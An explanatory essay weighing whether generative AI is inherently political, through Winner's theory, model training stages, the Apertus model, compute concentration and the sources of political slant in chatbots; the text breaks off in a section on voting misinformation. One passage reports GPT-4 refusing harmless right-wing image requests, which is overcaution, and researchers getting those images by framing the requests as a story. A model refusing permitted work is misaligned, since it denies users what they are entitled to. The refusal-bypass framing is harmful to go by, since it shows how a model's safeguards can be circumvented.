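# Is generative AI inherently political? The disputes over truth, jobs and training data

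## The dispute and the meanings of "political"

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from very large collections of existing work. Examples include ChatGPT, which answers questions in writing, and Midjourney, which makes pictures from descriptions. Critics' main complaints are that companies decide what the software presents as true, that employers use it in place of paid workers, and that developers trained it on the work of writers and artists without credit or pay. Many critics call generative AI political on these grounds, and some call it inherently political, meaning that no change of owner or law would make it otherwise. Others accept that the complaints matter but reject the word "political" because they see these as questions of economics, law or engineering.

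### An argument on a games forum

The disagreement turns up in ordinary conversation. By May 2024, members of EN World, a discussion site for players of tabletop role-playing games, were arguing about AI and creative work in a thread called *Technology is not the problem, protecting creators is*. One member recalled nearly writing a graduate thesis on using what people now call AI to simulate particle collisions, which would have helped physicists tune their detectors. The member wrote that nothing about that project was political, although the uses of AI discussed in the thread were.

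Another member conceded the point and narrowed the claim. The member said people were having two separate conversations, one about who owns training data (the texts, images and recordings from which a model learns) and one about what society should do when automation upends people's livelihoods, and described all of this as "profoundly political".

The reply was that the question of artists' jobs was mostly economic and not really political. People could make it political, as they had with library books, vaccines and the shape of the Earth, but "That something can be made political doesn't mean it is."

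Several members objected. One pointed out that governments gain or lose power depending on economic performance, and that how to organise an economy is among the most divisive questions in politics. Another wrote, "Don't mistake partisan for political", and argued that any group decision about sharing power and resources is fundamentally political.

Nobody in this exchange denied that artists might lose work. The participants disagreed about the word "political", which mattered on EN World because the site's *Terms and rules* ask members to refrain from political discussion. One participant doubted that anybody could talk usefully about AI under such a rule. The same page forbids members from using the word "politics" to describe the inclusion of people different from themselves in games. Calling a subject political could mean that it deserved serious attention, but it could also be a reason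 to close the thread.

### How people build a generative model

The complaints concern different stages of making a model, so it helps to know where people make choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than 100 experts, describes six stages, which can be grouped here into collecting data, the main training run, fine-tuning and deployment. Most companies publish little about any of them. Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions, is a better example because *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the developers' choices and often their reasons.

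Developers gather training material, much of it from the web, and then discard a good deal of it. The Apertus team used only public data sets and left out paywalled sources and anything whose licence bars commercial use. It also followed robots.txt files, in which website owners tell automated crawlers to keep out, and applied them retroactively, so if an owner opts out this year, the team also drops copies from earlier years. The amount of data removed can depend heavily on how developers treat sites with no robots.txt file on record. For MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images, the MINT-1T team treated such sites as permitted and dropped only those that had opted out, which removed about 2 per cent of the collection. Keeping only sites with a robots.txt file on record would have removed about 96 per cent.

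In the main training run, called pre-training, a text model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across billions or trillions of examples. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the error. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can afford it. Principles also influence technical choices at this stage. The Apertus team uses a technique called the Goldfish loss, which leaves a random subset of tokens out of the error calculation so that the model does not memorise passages. The team says it does this partly to respect copyright.

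Fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model how to behave and what kind of answer to prefer. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences among answers and reward the model for matching them. The Apertus team added a stage of its own for the smaller of its two models. A second AI model compared each Apertus answer with the team's published charter of principles and commented on how the answer could follow it more closely. Training then moved Apertus towards the probabilities it produced when it could see those comments. Xu and colleagues also tried letting Apertus criticise itself. That brought the answers closer to the charter, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent against 67.4 with the second model, but it lowered mathematics performance by roughly 3 per cent. They chose the second model to preserve Apertus's mathematical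 ability.

Deployment covers every step in making the model available to users. Developers add an interface and filters, and decide who may use the system and on what terms. The Apertus team released its model's weights openly, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model, but it asks people who download it to accept an acceptable use policy. The most capable models are available only through their owners' services. Employers then decide for themselves which tasks to hand over to the system and what to do with the people who used to perform them.

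The dispute over consent and payment arises from data collection. The dispute over truth is mostly about fine-tuning, though the choice of data matters too. Displacement, in which a machine takes over tasks that people were paid to do, happens after deployment. Labour is also involved earlier, because developers rely on large numbers of people to label data.

### Four meanings of "political"

The members of EN World were talking past one another partly because the word has at least four meanings in this dispute.

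- In the governmental sense, a matter is political if it concerns what governments do or ought to do. In July 2025 the Trump administration issued orders that tie federal money to "politically neutral" AI systems, a case that *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) discusses.
- In the power sense, a matter is political if it concerns how power, resources and authority are shared out among people, inside or outside government. CISAC, the umbrella organisation for authors' societies, complains that AI companies do not want to pay for the human work on which their products depend.
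- In the contested sense, a matter is political if people openly disagree about it in public. The EN World thread qualified, whatever its members concluded.
- In the partisan sense, a matter is political if it divides people by the party they support. If one party's voters wanted AI companies to pay artists and the other party's voters did not, payment would be a partisan question.

The power sense of "political" dates back at least to 1936, when the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described politics as a matter of "who gets what, when, how". *What is politics?* (2016), an introductory course from The Open University, points out that this definition includes economic distribution. By Lasswell's definition, then, the question of artists' jobs could be political even if it is "mostly" economic.

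The British political theorist Bernard Crick defined politics more narrowly, as a way of conciliating differing interests within one unit of rule by giving each a share of power in proportion to its importance to the whole community's welfare and survival. He saw it as an alternative to violence and coercion. A law that made AI companies and authors' societies bargain over licences for training data would be politics in Crick's sense. A company that copies whatever it can reach exercises power without conciliating anyone, so in Crick's terms CISAC's complaint would be that there has been too little politics.

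Leftwich (2004), in *What Is Politics?*, sorts definitions of politics by where they locate it. On the arena view, politics happens only in certain institutions, normally in societies with states, while on the process view it happens wherever there are people, including in societies without a state. He asks whether bargaining between managers and workers over pay is politics or only an expression of market forces, and allows that it might be both. Nearly the same question came up on EN World twenty years later. Leftwich also warns that a definition affects what evidence researchers look for. A researcher who takes the arena view of generative AI will study statutes, court rulings and government purchasing, and one who takes the process view will also want employment contracts and licence terms.

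Leftwich does not expect universal agreement, and thinks that arguments about the definition are themselves political. The forum is a small example, because its rules exclude politics and whoever defines the word influences what members may discuss. Some definitions may still suit a particular purpose better than others. The fairest way to test the claim about generative AI is to use the power sense, because that is what the claim's defenders usually mean when they spell it out. But showing that AI is political in this sense does not show that it is partisan or that governments ought to step in.

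### Three claims in one question

The word "inherently" adds a second difficulty, because people who ask whether generative AI is inherently political may be asking about any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

One meaning is that generative AI has political effects, in that it changes who holds power, money or authority. Supporting this claim requires evidence that AI is causing such changes, but not evidence of anyone's motives. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) similarly argues that a model can influence its users without having intentions, and it treats even a "neutral" register as a position.

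A different claim is that people chose the design for political reasons, which depends on their motives. Sometimes the evidence is public. According to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version of the Swiss model, its developers trained it to reflect "constitutional values" on controversial topics. The American orders of July 2025 put outside pressure on the same stage of development. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* argues that because "political bias" and "truthfulness" are open to dispute, the orders turn federal contracts into a way of disciplining developers. It is much harder to establish whether a given company changed its model in response. The same paper mentions, but only as an anecdote, a change in how politically forthright OpenAI's GPT-5 was compared with its predecessor. Xu and colleagues observe that users of most released models can see the behaviour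 but not the intent behind it.

The remaining claim is that generative AI could not exist without political consequences, which is what "inherently" ought to mean. No amount of evidence about its effects can settle this. Studies of job losses, for example, can show what happened under today's employers and laws, but not whether it was unavoidable. The political theorist Langdon Winner used a stricter definition, reserving "inherently political" for technologies that require, or strongly favour, a particular arrangement of power.

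The claim of necessity has philosophical defenders. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), a chapter about autobiographies that language models generate, draws on Hannah Arendt to argue that the political is "intrinsic" to how technologies shape a shared world, not an "add-on". But the argument covers technologies in general, so if it succeeds, telephones and clocks are inherently political too, and we learn little about generative AI in particular.

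The Open University course draws nearly the opposite lesson from Arendt, who held that politics has no essence. On this account, nothing need be political by nature, but anything may become political through context and interpretation. In 2013 Moroccan authorities charged two teenagers with public indecency after pictures of them kissing appeared on Facebook. Protesters then staged a "kiss-in" outside parliament, and the couple's kiss became a political statement, though they apparently never meant it as one. On this view, the EN World member who separated being political from becoming political drew an empty distinction, because becoming political is the only way to be political. But anyone who defends the word "political" on these grounds has to drop "inherently".

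### The argument in steps

The case for calling generative AI inherently political can be put as an argument with numbered steps:

1. A matter is political if it concerns how power, resources and authority are shared out among people.
2. The people who fine-tune a generative model must favour some answers over others, and on disputed subjects no choice is neutral.
3. Generative AI takes over tasks that people were paid to do, and changes who keeps the gains.
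4. A generative model learns from other people's work, and somebody decides whether those people have a say, get credit or receive payment.
5. So generative AI has political effects (from 1 to 4).
6. Under any owner and any law, nobody could build and use generative AI without settling the matters in 2, 3 and 4 somehow.
7. So generative AI is inherently political (from 1 and 6).

The argument leaves out the claim about political motives in design because it does not need that claim. A developer with no political aims would still have to choose a default for websites that do not specify whether they allow crawling.

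The EN World member who answered "mostly economical" rejects premise 1. If the governmental sense of "political" replaces that premise, step 5 holds only where governments act or ought to act. Premise 1 may also be too broad, since rents and bread prices concern the sharing of resources too. Surveys of what ordinary people call political are relevant to that objection.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a paper on the 2026 Swedish election, supports Premise 2. It notes that political neutrality has competing and sometimes incompatible meanings. For instance, a chatbot that gives every party equal space cannot also give each party space in proportion to its votes. The paper adds that avoiding political judgment completely is not feasible.

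Premise 3 is a matter of fact about employers and markets, and needs figures.

The first half of premise 4 is close to true by definition, which is why the particle simulator does not refute the argument. Software that imitates collisions in a detector does not learn from other people's novels and paintings, so it is not generative AI as defined here. The simulator refutes the claim that all AI is political, but not the narrower claim about generative AI. This also means that part of the "inherent" politics comes from the definition.

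The claim that generative AI is "inherently" political depends on premise 6, which has uneven support. The premise looks strongest on truth, because fine-tuning has to reward something. On training data, Apertus is evidence that developers can respect owners' wishes more than the law may require, but also that the question remains when they do. The premise is weakest on jobs. If a laboratory built a generative model and never let employers use it, nobody would lose work to it, although a technology that nobody uses is an odd basis for an argument.

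Even if premise 6 is true, it shows only that some settlement is unavoidable. Generative AI meets Winner's stricter test only if it pushes societies towards one particular settlement, such as control by a handful of very large owners. The cost of the main training run is a reason to suspect that it does, though a publicly funded model with open weights casts doubt on this.

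## What would make a technology inherently political

The stricter test comes from Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986, first published in 1980), which defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with whatever people do within those arrangements. This is close to the power sense of "political" but leaves out resources, so money matters only so far as it changes who has power over whom.

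He also preferred the plural "technologies", meaning particular pieces or systems of hardware, and asked his question about one of them at a time. A conclusion about the atom bomb does not settle the question for the bicycle, so his test is more useful here than an argument that all technology is political.

### Designs that settle a dispute

Some technologies are political because someone's design choice settled an issue in a community. Winner's best-known example is the work of Robert Moses, who directed the building of roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Moses built some 200 low overpasses above Long Island's parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Relying on Robert Caro's biography, Winner wrote that Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways, and so to keep poor and black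 New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach.

In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II added pneumatic moulding machines to the foundry of his reaper works in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines were largely untested. Unskilled men could run them, but the castings were worse than before and cost more. McCormick was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders at the time, and the machines let him get rid of the skilled men who had organised it. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

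A machine can shift power without a deliberate plan like McCormick's. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a harvester that cuts tomato plants, shakes off the fruit and, in later models, sorts it electronically. They also bred tomatoes that were tough enough to survive this, but less tasty. The machine saved five to seven dollars a ton over hand picking, but each one cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the machine's developers had not wanted to concentrate tomato growing in fewer hands. Winner attributed the result to decades of agricultural research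 that had favoured big producers.

Of all his examples, the harvester looks most like generative AI because it is expensive, cuts costs, takes over people's work and leaves fewer, larger owners. Yet he did not call it inherently political. He grouped it with the bridges and the moulding machines, as a technology for which one can easily imagine a similar device with very different consequences. So a machine can be too expensive for small producers to stay in business and eliminate 32,000 jobs without meeting his stricter test.

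With flexible technologies like this, people decide first whether to have the technology at all, and then which features it will have. The electronic sorters were a later addition to the harvester, and in Winner's view they changed the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming. People have the most freedom when a technology is new, because equipment, investment and habit soon fix the early decisions. He compared making these decisions to passing laws that will bind later generations.

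Generative models do not quite fit that last point. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) argues that social media algorithms, which recalibrate constantly, have politics in a less determinate way than a bridge does. The same seems true of a model that a company hosts on its own computers, because the company can retrain it and change its answers for every user, whereas Moses could not have raised 200 bridges in a week. But only the owner has this flexibility, so users may be worse placed than the bus passengers, who knew where the bridges were.

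### Technologies that leave no choice

Winner kept the phrase "inherently political" for cases without such flexibility, in which adopting a technology means accepting a particular form of political life. He found a bold statement of the idea in "On Authority", Friedrich Engels's 1872 essay against the anarchists. Engels argued that even if a revolution gave workers ownership of the factories, a cotton mill would still run to the timing of its steam engine, so the workers would still have to keep fixed hours and obey whoever coordinated the work. He thought the same of railways and of ships at sea. Marx, in *Capital*, expected machinery to make the old hierarchical division of labour obsolete, so the two seem to have disagreed about what machines require.

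The strong version of this argument is that a technology requires certain social conditions, much as a car requires wheels. Winner meant a practical requirement. A ship whose crew votes on every change of course is logically possible, but Plato thought that no reasonable person would sail on it. The weak version is that a technology is strongly compatible with certain conditions but does not require them. Many advocates of solar energy argued that it was compatible with democracy in this way. Small installations spread over many communities suit local self-government, though a dictatorship could use them too.

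The conditions may also lie inside the technical system or outside it. Engels wrote about relations within the mill and treated their effect on the rest of society as a separate question, while the solar advocates wrote about society at large.

Longo and Coeckelbergh describe a later, finer scale by Jenny Davis, which grades how strongly an object pushes people towards or away from an action. An object can rule an action out, discourage or encourage it, or merely allow it. The scale is useful because a technology can favour a form of politics without dictating it. But it also makes "inherently" harder to apply, because almost anything counts as inherently political at the weak end.

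The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case of a strong, internal requirement. Because it is so destructive, any state that has one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, must keep it under a rigid, centralised chain of command. He added that democracies must try to keep the habits of that chain of command from spreading to the rest of public life.

Railways are a less clear case. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that nineteenth-century railways needed large hierarchies of professional managers, because small family firms could not keep so many trains and so much track in working order. Winner accepted that systems like these are highly compatible with central control, but did not think anybody had settled whether they require it. Defenders of workers' control pointed to car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that they do not.

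Winner wrote in this part of the essay that the issue is how choices about technology affect "the form and quality of human associations", not how many jobs a technology will create, how much income it will generate or how many pollutants it will add. People who call generative AI inherently political often start from lost jobs. If a studio replaces its illustrators with software, they lose their income. That is a serious loss, but it does not show that the software brings any particular pattern of authority with it. To establish that generative AI is inherently political in Winner's sense, someone would have to show, for example, that every workplace using it must put the remaining staff under tighter control.

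Job losses can still be political in other ways. An employer who bought AI to break a union would be doing what McCormick did. That would clearly be political, but because of the employer's purpose rather than the technology itself.

### Was the bridge story true?

The example that made the essay famous may be wrong. *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces the story to two conversations that Caro reported, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a planner who recalled stopping to measure a bridge with a yardstick. Joerges knew of no earlier source for Moses's intention. He also learned that American parkways in general excluded trucks and buses because their designers meant them as long parks for pleasure driving, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. People without cars could still reach the beaches of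 Long Island by rail and by ordinary roads, and engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have cost much more.

Later evidence partly supported the story. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, had long doubted it. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, he compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, found that Moses's were substantially lower, and concluded that Shapiro was right. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average clearance on the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. Campanella still agreed that the ban on buses had nothing to do with race.

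If both men are right, Moses built low bridges over roads that buses could not legally use. The bridges would still have made it harder to let buses in later, because a government could repeal the ban with a vote but would have to rebuild the bridges.

The claim about generative AI does not depend on whether the bridge story is true. The bridges, the moulding machines and the harvester all illustrate designs that settle a dispute, while the stricter category rests on the bomb. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, notes that historians largely discount the story about Moses's intentions, but thinks an essay with a doubtful example can still be right. Winner (2020) takes a similar view in his preface to a new edition of *The whale and the reactor*, where he writes that the bridges can prompt people to look for other examples whatever one thinks of them. He also places the bridges over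 the Long Island Expressway there, which is a different road. Joerges had already compared the retelling of the story to a game of Chinese whispers.

Joerges disputed more than the facts about Moses. In *Scams cannot be busted*, a reply to critics, Joerges (1999) doubted that Winner's claims about technical artefacts hold for any artefact. He proposed to look for the power of things in the words of the people who speak for them. This works fairly well for the bridges, whose effect depended on traffic rules, train fares and who owned a car. It works badly for the bomb, because a state that lets any junior officer launch a warhead will soon have a serious problem, however people talk about the weapon.

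### Tools, users and social systems

A more common objection is that people have politics and things do not. On this view, a language model is just a tool for producing text, as a knife is a tool for cutting. Winner acknowledged that the objection has some merit, because looking for good or evil in steel and transistors can excuse the people responsible.

His reply is that some consequences come before any use. A candidate can use television to win votes, but a driver on the parkway used Moses's bridges innocently, to get from one place to another. If Caro was right, the bridges had shut out the buses before the first driver arrived. Similarly, when a user asks a chatbot to explain a strike, the developers have already chosen, in fine-tuning, what kind of answer the model tends to give, and the user's good intentions do not change that.

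Williams (2026) makes a more moderate reply in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*. A design makes some uses easy and others hard but not impossible, so people who do not resist it will mostly do what is easiest. Williams thinks that makers build their values into things, consciously or not, but also insists that neither AI nor its present forms are inevitable. Together, these claims are a reason to reject both the neutral-tool view and the word "inherently".

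Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024) argue in *A world model* that the technical method is itself political. A generative model estimates the probability distribution its training data came from, then samples from that estimate to produce something new. They describe a demonstration by the software company Palantir in which a military operator asks a language model what to do about enemy equipment and receives three options: an air strike, long-range artillery or a tactical team. They ask what a model would have to learn from to suggest de-escalation, or a second look at the evidence. The question is a good one, but the operator had asked for three ways to *target* the equipment, so a defender of neutral tools can fairly reply that the violence came from the request.

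The example is better evidence that design and use produce the outcome jointly. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* supports that reading. It locates the politics of AI in how people use and interpret these systems over time, and warns against reducing it to what is hidden inside the "black box". The neutral-tool view also has a practical problem. A person who misuses a knife can be held to account, whereas *From Bias to Positionality* describes a model's output as "assertion without asserter", because nobody can hold a model to account for what it produces. If developers then blame users and users blame developers, the neutral-tool view lets both avoid responsibility.

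Other critics think only the social system around a technology matters. Winner agreed that this view is a healthy corrective to people who treat technology as a force of nature. Taken literally, though, it would mean that students of politics could study a machine as they would a tax, without asking how it works. Bruno Latour, the French sociologist, took a position in between. As Joerges reports it, he held that the power of a thing depends on how people combine it with other things. A door that closes automatically, for example, hinders anyone carrying boxes, rich or poor, but rich people seldom have to carry boxes.

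Models with open weights let us test these views, because the same model can be used in very different places. If a Swiss school and an American law firm both download Apertus, they get identical weights, and so the same tendencies to favour some answers over others, until one of them retrains its copy. Those tendencies do not come from the school or the firm, so the social setting cannot explain everything. But how the answers affect anyone's authority in a classroom or legal practice depends heavily on the setting.

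### Training a model and running one

Winner wrote that within a single system, some aspects may be flexible and others intractable. A ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but one at the dock needs only a caretaker. For generative AI, the natural division is between training a model and running the finished one.

In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, starts from George Orwell's observation that tanks suit despotism because they are complex, expensive and hard to make, while muskets and rifles are "inherently democratic". When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Stanley thought it looked like a tank, since only a few giant companies had the skill, data and money to build such a model. By August 2025 he was less sure, because more organisations could build models and developers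 had compressed them enough that people could do useful work with them on local machines.

Stanley proposes to watch whether training and running models stays a kind of "big science" like the Manhattan Project, whether people can run the models they want on their own hardware, and whether open models and open research stay healthy. He expects the answer to depend partly on how the science develops and partly on policy. His position is therefore weaker than the strong version of the claim, which fits the atom bomb because the bomb's need for a chain of command was clear from the start.

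Training the most capable models requires money and chips that few organisations have. All the chips work on one set of weights, under one set of decisions about what data to keep and what behaviour to reward. Engels argued that factories need authority whoever owns them, and the same applies here. If a government took over the laboratory, somebody would still have to coordinate the work and make those decisions.

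But this is a thin sort of politics. A motorway tunnel also takes pooled money, a large organisation and somebody in charge, and few people call tunnels inherently political. The requirement also leaves open who that somebody is. Public institutions in Switzerland built Apertus. A parliament could vote on a model's charter, and so could a panel of citizens. (Apertus is only partial evidence. It shows that a public body can build and publish a large model, but not that one can keep up with the leaders.)

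The claim that training pushes power towards a few very large owners has more substance. Neff argues that AI tends towards centralisation and control, and reports that two American companies control 55 per cent of the world's cloud computing capacity, the rented computing on which much AI depends. Amazon is Neff's example of how this happened. It sold books in the 1990s, partly because well-organised data about them already existed, and later began renting other firms the computing infrastructure that now supports much of the AI industry.

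This is strong evidence of concentration but weaker evidence of inherent politics. For Winner, the important question was whether a pattern of authority comes from intractable properties of a technology or was imposed by some group for its own purposes. Neff's history largely describes a business strategy that began long before generative AI. Neff also concludes that democracy's survival depends on rebuilding digital technologies around public accountability, which would be hopeless if concentration were built into the technology. Winner came to a similar view of innovation in general. By 2020 he was calling technological innovation and political oligarchy "fraternal twins", but he blamed the aims that new technologies had served and still hoped for better aims.

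The tomato harvester is also a problem for the argument. It was too expensive for small growers and the industry concentrated, yet Winner still counted it as flexible. Frontier training differs from the harvester only if no redesign could remove its high cost, and nobody has shown this. There is still a reason to expect the pressure toward concentration to last, because "frontier" is a relative term. If training becomes ten times cheaper, a rich laboratory can spend the savings on a larger run and stay ahead of everyone who cannot. Falling costs may therefore spread good models widely while the richest laboratories keep their lead. How much that matters outside the industry depends on whether people need the newest model or only a good one.

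Once a model is trained, an owner who keeps it closed can filter what users learn, refuse to serve some of them and record what they ask. Stanley fears all of these, and points to credit card companies, which already block payments to some lawful recipients. The maker of an open model can't do any of this to someone who runs it on local hardware, and that person can also retrain the model to favour different answers. The owner of a closed model could lose most of this control by publishing the weights, so the control comes from a decision about release and, like the politics of Winner's bridges, isn't inherent in the technology.

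Politics can still change the effects of either arrangement later. Stanley recalls that Soviet dissidents copied forbidden texts on photocopiers, and that some copiers now print hidden marks that link a page to a particular machine. Broadcast television lends itself to despotism, but independent ownership, free speech rights and competition rules can offset that.

The musket comparison partly breaks down because a country gunsmith could make a musket, while hardly anyone who runs an open model could have trained it. These users can run their present model independently, but they depend on some large organisation for the next one. If the organisations that publish weights stopped doing so, people could go on using the old models, but those models would fall further behind the leading ones.

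### What AI draws into government

Much of the recent scholarship on Winner and AI deals with algorithms in general or with single cases of bias. Keymolen and van der Haak (2026), in *Artificial Intentions*, apply his stricter category to AI in government. They argue that AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure requires a new and more horizontal way of organising government, attracts partnerships with private companies, and settles certain environmental and labour conditions in advance.

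Keymolen and van der Haak say that AI *requires* the horizontal structure, which is the strong version of the claim, but only *attracts* the partnerships, which is the weak version. The weak version is surely right for partnerships. Keymolen and van der Haak want officials to recognise the inherent politics of AI so that officials can resist the growing power of companies in government, and there would be no point in resisting something unavoidable. A ministry could run an open model on its own machines, which would free it from a supplier who might raise prices or withdraw the service. It would still need well-organised data and staff who understood the system, and many ministries would be tempted to buy in both.

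The strong wording is more doubtful. If departments must share data to use AI well, they will need to cooperate across the usual lines of command. That is plausible for a system that combines tax, health and housing records, but less so for an official who uses a chatbot to tidy up a letter. The argument covers AI in general, and for generative AI it looks strongest where a government connects the model to its own records. The arrangement it describes is horizontal, whereas the bomb demands a rigid hierarchy. Winner's own solar example also suggests that an inherently political technology need not be authoritarian, though his readers sometimes assume it must be.

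### Plutonium and model weights

In one of Winner's examples, security measures required within an industry could spread to the rest of society. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and some people proposed recycling it as fuel when uranium ran short. If plutonium were in wide use, thieves or terrorists might steal it. Winner thought the need to guard it could justify background checks, covert surveillance, wiretaps and informers, first for workers in the industry and then for ordinary citizens. He cited a legal study by Russell Ayres, who expected that after a theft the case for "turning the country upside down to get it back" would be overwhelming.

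Winner admitted that these safety measures are not "required" in an absolute sense, since a society could decide to live with the risk. But he argued that once the plants exist, people come to see the measures as a practical necessity and dismiss objections based on liberty as "no way to run a railroad".

AI laboratories have something comparable to guard in the weights of their leading models. The weights are very expensive to train, but they are stored as a computer file, and a thief who copied it could use the model without the laboratory. A company that tightened its security in 2026 by vetting researchers, logging who opened the weights or searching people at the door could have defended each step in exactly the terms Winner predicted.

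The parallel is weaker than it looks, partly because these measures would govern only a company's own staff, as the discipline of the mill governed Engels's spinners. Banks and jewellers watch their staff too. Winner was worried for people who had never set foot in a nuclear plant. The equivalent for AI would be a state that vetted independent researchers, for example, or searched private computers for stolen weights. Another difference is that the police can recover stolen plutonium but can never be sure that they have found every copy of a file, so there is less reason to search a whole country after a theft and more reason for strict security beforehand.

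The main difference is that plutonium is dangerous whoever holds it, while laboratories often keep model weights secret for commercial reasons. The Apertus team doesn't need to protect its weights from theft, because anyone can download them. Where a laboratory guards its weights only to protect its income, its monitoring of staff results from its business model and would end under a different one.

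That would change if a model were dangerous in anybody's hands, for example because it could guide an amateur through making a weapon. Publishing its weights would then be reckless, whoever owned them. Governments would have grounds to forbid publication, to control who could run the model, and perhaps to look for people running it in secret. For such models, the strong version of Winner's claim could be true of running them as well as training them, and the need for such control would extend beyond the laboratory. Whether a model is that dangerous depends on its abilities, so the answer will vary from model to model.

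Only the weak version holds for generative AI as a whole, and it applies to frontier training. At present costs, that work is strongly compatible with control by a few very large organisations and hard to reconcile with control by small ones. The weak version also applies to the influence of private suppliers on governments. Neither version applies to running a model that anyone may download, since people can do that under almost any arrangement of authority. The sixth premise of the step-by-step argument, that somebody must settle the questions of truth, jobs and training data, may still be true. But that premise is about unavoidable decisions, and Winner used "inherently political" for technologies that make the decision for us.

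## Who sets the standard of truth for a model's answers

Premise 2 of the argument in steps, that nobody can fine-tune a model neutrally, is about disputed subjects, but many complaints about AI and truth are not. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, it has made a plain error, and anyone can get the right date from the election office. Some critics worry that AI makes unreliable text so easy to produce that it will crowd out reliable text. Others object to slant, meaning that a model favours one side of a question that facts alone cannot settle.

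### A question about the border

An example from OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) helps show where slant could come from. A mildly conservative user asks, "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" Economists can estimate what border policing costs, but no estimate can settle how a country should weigh security against the claims of asylum seekers. The wording also presupposes that the border is open, or might be.

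A model's answers depend first on its training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports an imbalance towards left-leaning documents in every collection of training data it covers, and an average correlation of 0.88, across policy issues, between the stances in the data and the stances that models express. The correlation means that models lean further left on the issues where their data do. It would still be 0.88 if fine-tuning then moved every answer the same distance to the left. The finding is therefore compatible with a remark by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, that fine-tuning probably introduced many of these biases. The people with influence at this stage are the developers who picked the collections and the millions who wrote the web pages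 in them, mostly without knowing they had any influence.

Human raters then compare the model's draft answers. Suppose one draft lists only costs, while another adds benefits and points out that the border has guards. Fine-tuning will favour whichever the raters prefer. The company hires the raters and writes their guidelines, but the raters' own opinions can also affect their choices. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) add that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which plausibly trains models to tell people what they want to hear.

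The company's written rules also help set the standard. OpenAI's test marks an answer down for covering only one side, unless the user asked for a one-sided explanation. Somebody at OpenAI has to decide whether a question about costs asks for one. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out the rules for its chatbot, Claude, which include avoiding unsolicited opinions and preferring neutral terms to loaded ones. "Open border" is arguably a loaded term, so a model that follows this rule might reword a question that uses it before answering.

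Anthropic rewards Claude in training for character traits that include respect for "traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats this trait as a concession to current political demands in the United States. That is doubtful, because Anthropic says it began training on such traits in early 2024, about a year before the present administration took office.

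A chatbot also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see, before the user's first message. A company can rewrite this prompt without retraining the model. Anthropic publishes the one it uses on its own site and finds that it can make a substantial difference. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's rules on even-handedness and may configure the model to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Two people could therefore ask the same model the border question on different websites and get answers written under different rules.

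Models also refuse some requests. Motoki and colleagues asked GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT's paid version, for pictures of political themes from average, left-wing and right-wing perspectives. It refused some of the right-wing requests but none of the left-wing ones. When the researchers put the refused requests inside a story, the model produced the pictures, and the researchers found nothing apparently offensive in them.

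One company, and sometimes one person, makes most of these decisions. In July 2025 a user of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. By the next day he had released a version that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning too few births to keep the population level. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, describes this episode and cites a *New York Times* comparison of Grok's May and July versions, in which more than half of the answers to a set of political questions had moved to the right. Because no evidence could settle which threat is the biggest, Musk was replacing an answer he disliked rather than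 correcting an error.

### Wrong answers about voting

A voting deadline is the opposite case, since the law fixes the answer. Suppose someone in Nevada asks a chatbot for the last day to register by mail. The model has learned from pages about earlier elections and other states. If it doesn't look anything up, it gives a date that fits those pages, which may be wrong. People call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. If the chatbot searches the web, it may still find a page from 2024 and accurately report the old rules.

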